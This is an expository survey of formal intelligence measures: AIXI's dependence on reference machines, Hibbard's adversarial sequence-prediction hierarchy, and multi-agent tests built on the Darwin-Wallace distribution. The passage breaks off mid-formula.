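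The theorem is that for every computable policy π, universal mixture ξ and ε > 0, there is a mixture ξ′ that can make π's next action the only optimal one. This holds after any history consistent with π in which π's expected future value under ξ is more than ε. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior, because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version that doesn't require the mixture to be one of the environments. In that version, each environment has a twin with a much higher weight, which behaves identically as long as the agent follows π but punishes any departure.

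Suppose the task is to predict a sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will also get a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. If AIXI maximized only the next reward, the threatened punishment for deviating from π would not affect its choices, and it would succeed at the task. Even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what the actions it avoids would have earned.

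Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of m steps. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask and swaps the agent's action for the other one at each step where the mask has a 1. All masks have the same weight, so both actions have the same expected consequences at every step. Every policy is therefore optimal, and all agents get the same score.

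### What the theorems imply for the score

For any margin ε, however small, Leike and Hutter prove the following:

- Given any universal mixture for computing the score, there is another such that an AIXI built on it scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
- Given any AIXI, there is a universal mixture on which it scores at most ε while the best policies reach at least 1 − ε. This mixture gives nearly all its weight to an environment that pays 0 for ever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 for ever otherwise.
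- Given any computable policy, there is a universal mixture on which it scores within ε of the maximum. "Do nothing" is such a policy.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality involves no weights, so AIXI has this property on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that every other policy has it too, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI. Suppose a rival does better than a policy π in some environment. Then the two policies choose different actions after some shared history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well as π in every environment.

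Combined with Hibbard's construction, this argument implies that no ranking of two agents that ever behave differently holds on every machine. At the point where the agents first differ, one computable environment favours the first agent's choice and another favours the second's. A machine that gives half the total weight to one of these environments, and almost none to the rest, ranks the agent favoured by that environment higher. On some machines, even an agent that acts at random ranks above a basic learner.

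### Can a better choice of machine help?

These results show that bad machines exist, but not that any machine people would actually choose is bad. Leike and Hutter say that we should regard the machines they constructed as unnatural, but it is difficult to define a natural one. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with moves more likely when the program that lets one machine simulate the other is short. Machines that are easy to simulate would come up often, and the long-run frequencies might have served as a neutral weighting, but Müller found that no stable frequencies exist.

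A weaker rule would require the machine and some standard machine U to be able to imitate each other with short programs. This would exclude the indifference prior for an agent with a long lifetime, since by Leike and Hutter's bound, imitating U on that machine takes m bits. The rule is much less effective against dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.01, imitating U on the dogmatic machine takes only seven bits. Imitating the dogmatic machine on U takes at most the length of descriptions of U, π and ε, plus a fixed overhead. A size limit could therefore exclude a machine built around an elaborate policy, but not one built around "do nothing", which has a very short description. The rule also requires choosing U first, so it doesn't remove the need to choose a machine.

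Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with numbers as observations and actions, and with both a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a one-bit program from receiving half the weight. Hibbard chose numbers to make the environments resemble the physical world, which people describe mostly with numerical variables. This is a sensible way to build a test, but the choice of reference machine then depends on a judgement about which environments matter, as Hibbard accepts. Later tests have used small programming languages and language models as reference machines.

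Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Every environment then has a mirror image in which each reward changes sign, and they require the reference machine to give both the same complexity. To build such a machine, they take an existing one and make every program start with a keyword, POS or NEG. POS leaves the program's behavior unchanged, and NEG reverses the sign of every reward. Swapping the keyword therefore turns a program for an environment into an equally long program for its mirror image.

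On such a machine, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0, because it loses in each environment's mirror image whatever it earns by luck in the original, and the two have the same weight. An agent that treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards gets the original agent's score with the opposite sign. A policy of doing nothing therefore can't rank near the top when other agents score well above 0. A similar construction makes the score independent of the actions' names, so an agent can't score higher just for preferring the left button to the right.

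Symmetry removes only some of the bias. Alexander and Hutter's method can make any machine symmetric, including Hibbard's chess machine. Chess and reversed chess, in which losing is rewarded, then have a weight of 1/4 each. A champion that always plays to win gets 1 in chess and −1 in reversed chess, so its overall score is about 0. A champion that learned over a series of games which result was rewarded, and played for that result, could score nearly 1/2 while being useless at everything else.

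### Exploration, or a relative measure

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's trouble to a lack of exploration. Discounting forces the agent to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and relies on its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration, and on average over time its value approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever reference machine is used. But BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it already expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into an inescapable trap, since the best possible value inside the trap may be very low and easy to reach.

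Exploration also improves only the agent. The score would still use a particular machine's weights, and on some machines BayesExp would do badly.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the reference machine could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence, and a machine on which chess-related environments have short programs would measure chess intelligence. This view is coherent, and scores on a stated machine are well defined, but it gives up much of what made the measure attractive. Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every agent, and anyone who uses a relative score has to justify the choice of machine.

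### Is simplicity a good reason for the weights?

Restricting the machine makes sense only if simple environments should have more weight. Legg and Hutter justified this weighting by Ockham's razor. Hutter went further in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), describing Kolmogorov complexity as a universal, objective measure and science as the application of the razor. Lattimore and Hutter argued in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that a universal bias towards simplicity lets an algorithm succeed in all interesting problem domains. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI and still gives simpler universes a higher prior probability.

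The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg disputes the usual argument for this view, which is that Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity and provably converge on the truth, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), he replies that the same predictors can also be described without reference to simplicity. They are mixtures, with any computable positive weights, of all "effective" sources, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Such a mixture converges on the truth if the true source is one of its members. The theorem therefore shows only that a predictor that assumes an effective source will succeed if the source is effective.

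In the earlier example with three programs, we could give the longest program the largest weight and the shortest the smallest. The same bits would still eliminate the wrong programs, and only the errors along the way would differ. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that the ratio between the probabilities two machines assign to any given sequence can be "literally anything". *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews the dispute and describes it as unsettled.

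This criticism is more serious for the Legg-Hutter score than for prediction. A predictor with odd weights eventually recovers as it sees more data, but the score uses weights fixed before any data arrive. A guarantee that holds for all positive weights gives no reason to choose one set over another.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string of ten 0s. On a natural machine, the program for endless 0s is shorter than the program for ten 0s followed by 1s. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations, the second program is shorter, so the prior based on that machine may favour a 1 as the next bit. Defenders usually reply that priors based on different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. They also reply that programs can approximate these priors when critics object that nobody can compute them.

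Neth argues that the two replies don't work together. Like any computable predictor, each approximation fails on some computable sequence, to which it assigns probability zero. If two approximations exclude different sequences, they aren't guaranteed ever to agree, and more shared evidence may even drive them towards maximal disagreement. Accepting only approximations that exclude the same sequences would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which the prior was meant to avoid. Anyone who builds a real test has to use computable weights, and so can't count on long-run agreement to make the choice of reference machine harmless.

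*Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports that when the process producing the data is not a universal machine, some simple patterns are improbable. The simpler hypothesis is still often the more likely one, but exceptions are not rare, which somewhat weakens the case for preferring simpler hypotheses.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski welcome the idea of judging agents across a wide range of environments, but know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They call simplicity a vague notion that people interpret in very different ways, and they point out that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature and society. The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, because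 Kolmogorov complexity is exact once the reference machine is fixed, although the choice of machine remains vague.

A defender could answer that the weights in a test only have to reward agents that use Occam's razor, not represent beliefs about the real world. But Hibbard had already noticed a problem with carrying the razor over from prediction to testing. Solomonoff's rule treats programs as possible answers, and a shorter answer may well be better, but the score uses programs as test questions, and the longer ones arguably deserve more weight because they are usually harder.

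Dominitz and Manski describe a two-step procedure from decision theory for choosing under uncertainty. One first eliminates any option that is dominated, meaning that another is at least as good in all possible states of the world and better in some. One then chooses among the rest, and there are reasonable rules for this but no single best one. Leike and Hutter's theorem on Pareto optimality shows that the first step eliminates nothing if the options are policies and every computable environment is possible. The whole ranking then depends on how one weights the environments, or on the rule one uses instead of weights.

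## Rating a predictor by the opponents it learns to predict

In 2011, Hibbard proposed a ranking that needs no weights. It grades an agent by the hardest level of environments the agent can master. Each environment is an opponent in the same guessing game, and its difficulty depends on how much computing it does.

### A game for two programs

Hibbard introduced the game in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), three years before the ranking. He pointed out that the sequences we need to predict often come from other minds, which can see our predictions and may want them to fail, as in financial markets, warfare and politics.

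In the game, two programs called the predictor and the evader choose a bit at the same time, round after round. Each sees the other's choice only after making its own. The predictor wins the round if the bits match, and the evader wins if they differ. Both programs are deterministic. If x₁, x₂, … are the evader's bits and y₁, y₂, … are the predictor's guesses, then

xₙ₊₁ = e(y₁ … yₙ) and yₙ₊₁ = p(x₁ … xₙ)

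The predictor *learns* the evader if there is some round after which all its guesses are right, no matter how many errors it made before. A predictor that makes one error in every 100 rounds forever does not learn the evader.

Ordinary sequence prediction is the special case in which the evader ignores the guesses and computes each bit from the round number alone, so its output is a fixed computable sequence. Every computable predictor gets every bit of some such sequence wrong, so none of them can learn all evaders. A ranking therefore has to be based on how large a class of evaders each predictor can learn.

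One could limit the class by program length. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of at most n bits must be about n bits long or longer, because for every predictor there is a sequence that defeats it and has a program only slightly longer than the predictor. Legg also proved that once n is large enough, a given system of axioms cannot be used to prove that any particular predictor learns all these sequences. For reasonable choices of axioms and machine, this happens when n is around 1,000.

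By contrast, when computing time is limited, a single short program learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, at least from some point on. Hibbard's main theorem extends this result to evaders that react to the predictor's guesses.

### Why the player with more computing time wins

Let f be any computable, increasing limit on the number of computing steps per round. The theorem states that some predictor learns every evader that eventually stays within f, and that some evader escapes every predictor that eventually stays within f.

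The predictor works by elimination. Imagine a numbered list of all programs. Before each guess, the predictor does the following:

1. It takes the first n programs on the list, where n is the number of rounds played so far.
2. It gives each of them its own past guesses as input and runs them within the time limit.
3. It rejects any program whose output contradicts a bit that the evader has played, and passes over any that has not produced its next bit in time.
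4. It guesses the next bit of the first program that remains. If none remains, it guesses 0.

Suppose the evader is program number k. The predictor starts to consider program k after k rounds and never rejects it, because its output always matches the evader's moves. Once the evader keeps to the time limit, the predictor can make an error only by following a program earlier on the list. Each earlier program can cause at most one such error, because the error rules that program out. There are only k − 1 earlier programs, so the errors eventually stop.

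They may take a long time to do so. If the list runs from short programs to long ones, about a billion candidates precede a 30-bit program, and each could cause an error. Solomonoff's rule, by contrast, makes at most about 42 errors on a sequence generated by a 30-bit program. Hibbard's theorem requires only that the number of errors be finite.

The evader is the same program with every bit of its output flipped. It searches for a program that matches its opponent's guesses, works out the next guess and plays the opposite.

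The two halves of the theorem are consistent because the winning predictor exceeds the limit f. In round n, it has to run up to n programs, each for as many steps as f allows. An evader with a large enough limit can therefore simulate this predictor and escape it. A predictor with a still larger limit can learn to predict that evader, and so on without end. Hibbard calls the game a "computational resources arms race".

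The winning side may need an enormous amount of computing. With a limit of 2ⁿ steps, round 400 allows more than 10¹²⁰ steps, which is the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of the most elementary operations the universe could have performed in its history. The predictor for this limit would learn any sequence our universe could generate, but it would require too much computation to run here. Hibbard left open whether some efficient predictor could learn the same sequences.

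Hibbard tested whether the arms race also occurs with modest resources by running software experiments in which both players used lookup tables to learn each other's habits. A player's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually got all the table space and kept it. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because Hibbard's own rule gave the winner more resources. The experiments show that a bigger table gave enough of an advantage for one player to take over under this rule. Hibbard suggested that the same instability could explain growing income inequality since the start of the information economy, but gave no economic data to support this.

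When Hibbard made the players choose at random more often, neither could keep all the resources. A player that chooses by fair coin tosses wins half the rounds against any opponent, however powerful, so the theorem applies only to deterministic players. A predictor with enough computing time will still learn a program that only imitates randomness, because that program is on the list like any other.

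### A hierarchy of time limits

The measure of 2011 turns the theorem into a scale. It uses a list g₁, g₂, g₃, … of the primitive recursive functions, which are the functions that a program can compute using only ordinary arithmetic and loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. They include n², 2ⁿ and functions that grow far faster. The time limit for level m is

fₘ(k) = the largest value that any of g₁, …, gₘ takes at any input up to k

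A predictor's score is the highest m for which it learns every evader whose running time eventually stays below fₘ. The limits never fall from one level to the next, so each level contains all the evaders of the level below. Hibbard suggested starting the list of limits with slow functions, such as the constants from 1 to 100 followed by k, 2k, 3k and so on up to 100k. A predictor with a score of 150 would then learn every evader that eventually takes fewer than 50k steps in round k.

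If a primitive recursive function bounds an agent's computing time, the agent's score is finite, because an evader with a larger limit from the same list can simulate the agent and escape it. Each level is reached by some agent of this kind, so the scale has no top. Hibbard regarded this as an advantage over tests with a finite number of environments, because those tests can't tell agents apart above some level.

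The definition had a small error. An evader may take longer to respond to some guesses than to others, so its running time in round n depends on its opponent. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) correct this by using the longest running time over all possible sequences of guesses. After two guesses, for example, they use the longest of the evader's running times on 00, 01, 10 and 11.

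They also prove that no program can compute the score, or even tell in general which of two predictors has the higher one. Let p₁ be the predictor that always guesses 1. Its score is finite because it never learns the evader that always plays 0. Let p be a predictor with a much higher score. For any Turing machine M, build a predictor q that guesses 1 until M halts and then plays like p. If M halts, q scores higher than p₁. If M never halts, q gets the same score as p₁. A program that could always tell which predictor scores higher would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

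### Opponents with a limited memory

Hibbard's second version replaces Turing machines with finite-state machines, on the grounds that the universe seems to contain only a finite amount of information. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states, which are its only memory. In each round, its current state and its opponent's last bit determine its next bit and next state.

Level m now consists of all evaders with at most m states. There are finitely many of them, so if a predictor learns them all, there is a last round t in which it makes an error against any of them. Its score is the pair (m, t), where m is the highest level at which it learns every evader. A higher m is better, and for the same m a lower t is better, so this version rewards learning quickly.

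The lowest level is small enough to work through by hand. An evader with one state remembers nothing, so its bit can depend only on the last guess. This leaves four possible evaders: "constant 0", "constant 1", "copy the last guess" and "negate the last guess". The elimination predictor tries them in that order, and the guess before round 1 counts as 0. Against "negate", the game goes as follows:

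| Round | Candidate followed | Guess | Evader's bit | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant 0 | 0 | 1 | constant 1, negate |
| 2 | constant 1 | 1 | 1 | constant 1, negate |
| 3 | constant 1 | 1 | 0 | negate |
| 4 | negate | 0 | 0 | negate |
| 5 | negate | 1 | 1 | negate |

Against "negate", the predictor errs in rounds 1 and 3 and is right from round 4 on. Its round 2 prediction is correct only because "constant 1", the rule it is using, happens to agree with "negate" in that round. Against "constant 1" it errs only in round 1. It makes no errors against "constant 0" or "copy", but it never distinguishes the two, because an evader that copies a run of 0s also plays 0s.

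Its last error against any of the four is therefore in round 3. It does not master level 2, which includes an evader that alternates between 0 and 1. Two rounds against that evader rule out all four candidates, after which the predictor always guesses 0 and is wrong half the time. The predictor's score is (1, 3).

If the same predictor tries the candidates in the order "negate", "copy", "constant 0", "constant 1", its last error comes in round 2 and its score is (1, 2). The method is the same, but this order suits these opponents better. So t partly measures how well a predictor's starting assumptions match the test.

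For finite-state predictors the score is computable, unlike the score based on time limits. When two finite-state machines play each other, the combination of their states and last bits must eventually repeat. The game then cycles, so only the cycle needs to be checked for errors. The number of levels to check is also limited, because a predictor with s states can never get past level s. To escape it, an evader can run a copy of the predictor's machine and play the opposite of its output. The copy needs the evader's last bit as input, but the evader doesn't have to store this bit, because it is always the opposite of the guess the evader has just seen. One extra state handles the first round, so an evader with s + 1 states escapes in every round.

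The calculation soon becomes impossible in practice. An evader with m states has (2m)^(2m) possible rule tables, which is 4 for one state, 256 for two, ten billion for five and about 10²⁶ for ten. Many of these tables describe machines that behave identically, but the number of different evaders still grows too fast to test them all.

### The idea and the yardstick

Alexander and Hibbard argue that the measure based on time limits combines two separate ideas. It rates a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it learns can grow, and it measures that growth against Hibbard's list of functions, which they consider somewhat arbitrary. On the suggested list, going from level 150 to level 151 raises the limit from 50k to 51k steps, whereas going from 200 to 201 could raise it from 100k to 2ᵏ, depending on which function comes next. We can therefore infer little about the difference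 between two predictors from the difference between their scores. Also, all predictors that master every level score infinity, however much more they can do.

Real numbers can't perfectly measure how fast functions grow. Suppose we could assign every function a real number so that faster-growing functions always got larger numbers, with no upper limit on the numbers assigned. We could then choose functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … with numbers above 1, 2, 3 and so on. The function whose value at n is 1 + f₁(n) + … + fₙ(n) eventually exceeds every one of them, so its number would have to be larger than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number. Alexander and Hibbard therefore look at other ways to measure growth.

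Computer scientists usually classify running times with big-O notation. A running time is O(n²) if it eventually stays below some constant multiple of n². A predictor belongs to the class O(n²) if it learns every evader with such a running time. For any computable f, the elimination predictor belongs to the class O(f(n)) when its limit is n·f(n) + 1, because n eventually exceeds any constant. These classes make very fine distinctions, but they don't give one score per predictor, since a predictor in O(n³) is also in O(n²) and in the class for every other function that grows more slowly than n³.

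A second yardstick uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity: after 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1 and so on. A majorisation hierarchy assigns a function to each ordinal, and functions with larger ordinals eventually overtake those with smaller ones. Its slow-growing form begins like this:

| Ordinal | Function |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| ω | n |
| ω + 5 | n + 5 |
| ω·2 | 2n |
| ω² | n² |
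| ω^ω | nⁿ |

A predictor's score is, roughly, the largest ordinal for which the predictor can learn every evader limited by that ordinal's function. These scores are more meaningful than positions on Hibbard's list, because a much larger ordinal stands for a much larger limit. Scores can also be based on a fast-growing hierarchy, in which each new function applies the previous one n times. Its first three functions are n + 1, 2n and n·2ⁿ. With the same ordinals, this hierarchy can rate much stronger predictors, but it makes coarser distinctions. Both hierarchies have to stop somewhere, and all predictors beyond that point score infinity.

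The third yardstick makes the finest distinctions. It decides whether f grows faster than g by looking at the set of whole numbers n for which f(n) is greater than g(n). If the functions keep overtaking each other, both this set and the set of remaining numbers are infinite, so there must be a rule for which set decides the comparison. A free ultrafilter is a rule of this kind under which the results never contradict one another and no single number decides the outcome. Alexander and Hibbard use one to turn growth rates into surreal numbers, a system that contains infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, and so give every predictor a numerical score. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can construct one explicitly, so nobody can work out these scores, although they may be useful in proofs.

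### The hardest opponent or the average one

Unlike the Legg-Hutter score, Hibbard's ranking gives the most credit for hard opponents, and the version based on time limits doesn't penalize slow learning. The trick with the chess machine also fails here, because an evader with a short program only comes earlier in the predictor's list. This changes how many errors the predictor makes, but not whether it eventually stops making them.

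The choice of list still affects the ranking. If two time limits keep overtaking each other by enormous margins, a predictor built for one can fail against evaders built for the other, and the predictor whose limit comes first on the list may then rank higher. This dependence is milder than the dependence on a reference machine, because the order of two limits makes no difference when one of them eventually stays above the other.

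Another weakness of the ranking is that, unlike in an average, a single failure can outweigh any number of successes. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns two of the four one-state evaders, "constant 0" and "copy", but scores 0, the same as a predictor that learns none. A predictor that learned every evader with up to a thousand states except "negate" would also score 0. An average with equal weights would give the predictor that always guesses 0 a half and this one an almost perfect score.

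*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) discusses the compromise of plotting an agent's results against difficulty, a method adapted from the curves that psychologists use to analyse test questions. Such a curve would distinguish an agent that does well in a few hard environments from one that gets small rewards in many, a difference that a single number can hide. It would also show that the failure at "negate" is isolated. The drawback is that two curves can cross, in which case neither agent is better at every difficulty.

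Another way to avoid both weights and levels is to compare agents by an election. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* uses the same kind of election for agents in Legg and Hutter's model, counting each environment as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. This makes it possible to prove some general statements, such as, roughly, that one team is more intelligent than another if its members are. Strangely, though, if the Dog party wins one election and the Cat party wins the next with the same voters, the people who switched from Dog to Cat are enough to win a third by themselves. The result also depends on which ultrafilter is used.

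### Is skill at this game general intelligence?

Alexander and Hibbard argue for using the game to rate artificial general intelligence. They imagine an idealised system that understands and obeys commands in ordinary language. Someone orders it to act as a predictor and then cuts off all its input except the evader's bits. The system's behaviour from that moment defines a predictor, and the predictor's score becomes the system's score.

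They add that this measures the system's intelligence only approximately, because the system might be very intelligent at other things and poor at predicting sequences, or the reverse. One could just as well order it to play chess and use its chess rating. They prefer the prediction game partly because prediction seems closely connected with intelligence in general. They also prefer it because skill at the game has no upper limit, since for any predictor one can easily build another that learns to predict the same evaders and at least one more.

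The lack of an upper limit is an advantage over chess, where nobody can do better than perfect play. But it doesn't show that the higher levels measure anything general. Alexander and Hibbard suggest that a system might plausibly play by brute force, trying a series of time limits based on functions that it knows give an answer for every input. Its score would then depend on which fast-growing functions it knew, and the natural way to find such functions is to know about very large ordinals, a specialised topic in mathematics.

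The evaders at a high level include every program that runs within a generous time limit, and some of them output bits that encode the moves of a chess program or the digits of pi. A predictor that learns them all must handle an enormous variety of patterns. But the game does not require planning, which an agent needs even on Legg and Hutter's playground slide. The elimination predictor can reach any level by running programs and rejecting those that fail, without ever considering how a guess will affect the evader's later bits.

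*Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, a later paper by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hibbard, concedes some of this. It says that the test measures only the skill of playing this game and is useless for agents and environments that act at random. Hibbard had suggested letting a predictor pass if it is right in some fixed proportion of rounds above one half. This would help predictors that never stop making occasional errors, but no predictor can expect to be right more than half the time against an evader that tosses a fair coin.

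The most damaging objection follows from a remark Legg made before the measure existed. He noted that if the time needed to generate each bit is limited but the predictor's resources are not, learning to predict in the long run is trivial, because one short program can do it. Hibbard's levels have the same problem. Raising the elimination predictor from level 10 to level 1,000 only requires a larger time limit and more computing. The program hardly changes, so it is hard to see why it should count as far more intelligent.

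Hibbard accepts that computing resources are an important part of the score, but argues that it is useful to measure what an agent can do regardless of the resources it uses. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel had proposed a measure that adjusts for those resources. Tim Tyler's online tournaments for programs that play this game limit each player's computing, so a program can't win them just by running longer than its opponents.

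## Choosing which other agents to put in the test

Hibbard ranks opponents by their computing time, which suits a guessing game. In most other tasks that involve several agents, running time is a poor predictor of how hard the others are to beat or to work with, so a test designer needs another way to choose them.

### A circular problem

The complexity of a game's rules is a poor guide to how hard the game will be, because the difficulty also depends on the opponent. The rules of chess take the same number of bits to write down whoever is playing, but a beginner who beats an opponent that moves at random will lose every game against Kasparov. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes the problem as circular. To know how hard a social test is, we must first know how intelligent the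 other agents are, which is what the test is meant to measure.

If a designer picks some opponents and runs every agent against them, the results show which of two agents does better against those opponents, but they don't give a scale that applies to all agents. Adding other agents also doesn't automatically make a test social, because doing well among bacteria or sea sponges doesn't require what we would normally call social intelligence.

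A real test has to draw a sample of opponents, even though the Legg-Hutter score sums over every computable one. Under the score's simplicity prior, most draws are short programs that do things like repeat a fixed pattern. A program that detects another agent, infers its goal and responds to it has to be longer. The chance of drawing a particular 50-bit program is about one in 10¹⁵, and for a 1,000-bit program it is about one in 10³⁰¹. Many different programs may behave socially, which improves the odds of drawing one, but not enough to help in practice.

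*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) calls it "virtually impossible" to generate a social environment at random. Hernández-Orallo ran into this problem with a class of test worlds designed in 2010. Each world contained the agent under test and two others controlled by randomly drawn programs. These programs were so simple that social behaviour was very difficult to find. Researchers suspected that this was one reason why humans and simple learning algorithms later got similar scores on a test of this kind.

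### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and four co-authors proposed to turn the circle into a recursion. They start with random agents and repeatedly select those that do well among the agents of the previous generation. They call the result the Darwin-Wallace distribution, after the two discoverers of natural selection. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw an environment μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and draw each of the agents in it independently with probability 2^(−K(π)). This is generation 0, and most of its agents are very simple.
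2. Let the agents interact for a number of steps and collect rewards.
3. With some probability, replace the environment with a new one from the same prior.
4. Remove each agent with a probability that depends on its past rewards, and fill its place with a draw from the current distribution of agents.
5. Take the resulting mix as the agent distribution of the next generation, and go back to step 2.

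At generation *i*, the probability of a particular environment with a particular set of agents is

2^(−K(μ)) × pᵢ(π₁) × pᵢ(π₂) × … × pᵢ(πₘ)

where pᵢ is the distribution of agents in that generation. Selection changes only the agents. The prior over environments stays the same throughout.

The following example covers one generation with three agents. The program lengths and rewards are invented, as is the rule that an agent's chance of survival equals its average reward.

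| Agent | Length | Generation 0 | Average reward | Survivors | Replacements | Generation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1 bit | 50% | 0.2 | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Walk in circles | 2 bits | 25% | 0.4 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Follow others | 2 bits | 25% | 0.8 | 20% | 15% | 35% |

Forty percent of the population survives, and new agents drawn in the original proportions of 50:25:25 fill the other 60% of places. The follower's share rises from 25% to 35%, and it would reach about 47% in generation 2 if the rewards stayed the same. But the rewards would probably change with the population, because a follower gets less reward when most of the other agents are followers too.

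Under these rules, an agent's share can at most double in one generation, because at best all its copies survive and it also gets a part of the replacements equal to its previous share. An agent whose shortest program has 1,000 bits starts with a share of 2^(−1000), so it needs at least 999 generations to make up half the population. Each extra bit of complexity can add another generation. In a simulation with a million agents, the 1,000-bit agent would almost certainly never appear, and the procedure includes no mutation that could build it from simpler ones.

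This is one reason nobody can compute the distribution in practice. Another is that both of its priors are uncomputable. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues call the process "apparently intractable" and regard the distribution mainly as a guide to the kind of society a test should contain.

When agents are selected by reward over many generations, later generations provide a more demanding test, because their members have succeeded against earlier ones. Since the environment keeps changing, an agent that has mastered a single game has little advantage. But selection favours agents that earn reward in any way, whether by cooperating with others, exploiting them, or being good at tasks in which the others make no difference. If most of the environments are of this last kind, the population may become very capable after many generations without becoming particularly social.

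As a practical substitute, the 2011 proposal also suggested filling the environments with existing AI algorithms whose intelligence has already been tested. This requires an intelligence test that works with several agents at once.

### Six agents in nine-cell worlds

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues built a test of this kind in 2012. Each of its worlds has nine cells connected by passages. Two special agents called Good and Evil follow repeating routes through the cells. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones, all between −1 and 1. A reward halves in value at each step until an agent enters the cell and collects it. Good and Evil behave alike apart from the sign of their rewards, so a single agent that moves at random scores 0 on average.

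The researchers tested six agents, three of which follow fixed rules. The oracle knows where Good will go next and moves there if it can. The follower moves to Good's cell if that cell is adjacent, and otherwise moves at random while trying to avoid Evil. The third moves at random. The other three, Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning, are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They keep tables of how much reward to expect in each situation they have observed, and update these tables after every step. The researchers had tuned all three for worlds without competitors.

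When each agent was alone in the world, the follower scored slightly above 0.5 and the oracle did better still. The learners were slow, but they approached the follower's score after 10,000 steps. In the competitive version, agents in the same cell split its reward equally. The learners' scores then fell sharply:

| Agents in the world | Learners' average reward |
|---|---|
| One learner alone, 10,000 steps | Approaching the follower's 0.5 |
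| All six agents | About the same as the random agent |
| Three learners and the random agent, 10,000 steps | Below 0.02 |
| Three learners only, 100,000 steps | Q-learning and SARSA near 0.2, QV-learning about 0.1 |

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the learners' poor results on the size of their tables. Another agent can be in any of nine cells, so each added agent multiplies the number of possible observations by up to nine. Two other agents can multiply it by 81, and five by 59,049. The follower needs no table, and it picked up almost all the reward that the oracle lost to competition. Strong opponents were not the main cause, since the learners still did badly after the oracle and the follower had left.

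In the cooperative version, every agent received the average of all the agents' rewards. With all six agents present, the learners did no better than when they competed. When the only other agent was the random one, the learners did worse than when they competed. An agent can tell little about whether its own move was good from a reward averaged over four agents. Without the random agent, the learners did slightly better cooperating than competing, with SARSA gaining the most and QV-learning the least.

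In the last experiment, a team of two Q-learning agents played against a team of two SARSA agents. The teams did about equally well, but within each team one agent typically scored around 0.13 and the other close to 0. Some of this gap arises because the researchers put the better member of each team first before averaging, which would produce a gap even between identical agents whose luck varied.

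Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that even unintelligent agents make a test much harder. A single generation of the Darwin-Wallace process might therefore make a big difference, and a test might not need opponents as intelligent as the agents it measures. The experiments support the conclusion about difficulty for these three learners, but they don't show that the test became more social, because the random agent made it harder just by adding noise and enlarging the learners' tables. A learner that treats similar observations alike, as later systems based on neural networks do, might cope much better, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test such methods. They also guess that humans would manage in these worlds, but they did not test any.

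The earlier tests relied on a link between a world's complexity and its difficulty. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also examined this link, using the gzip-compressed size of each world's description as a rough substitute for its Kolmogorov complexity. When three learners were present, they still did best in the simplest worlds, but complexity predicted their results less reliably than it had for an agent on its own.

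### A definition that leaves the agents open

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo took a different approach in 2014. They wrote down a formula for social intelligence with the choice of agents as an explicit parameter, and then asked which choices would make a good test. An environment in their formula has a number of slots, such as White and Black in chess, and a line-up is a list of the agents that fill the other slots. The social intelligence of a policy π is

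Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) Σ w(i, μ) Σ w(l) R(π, μ, i, l)

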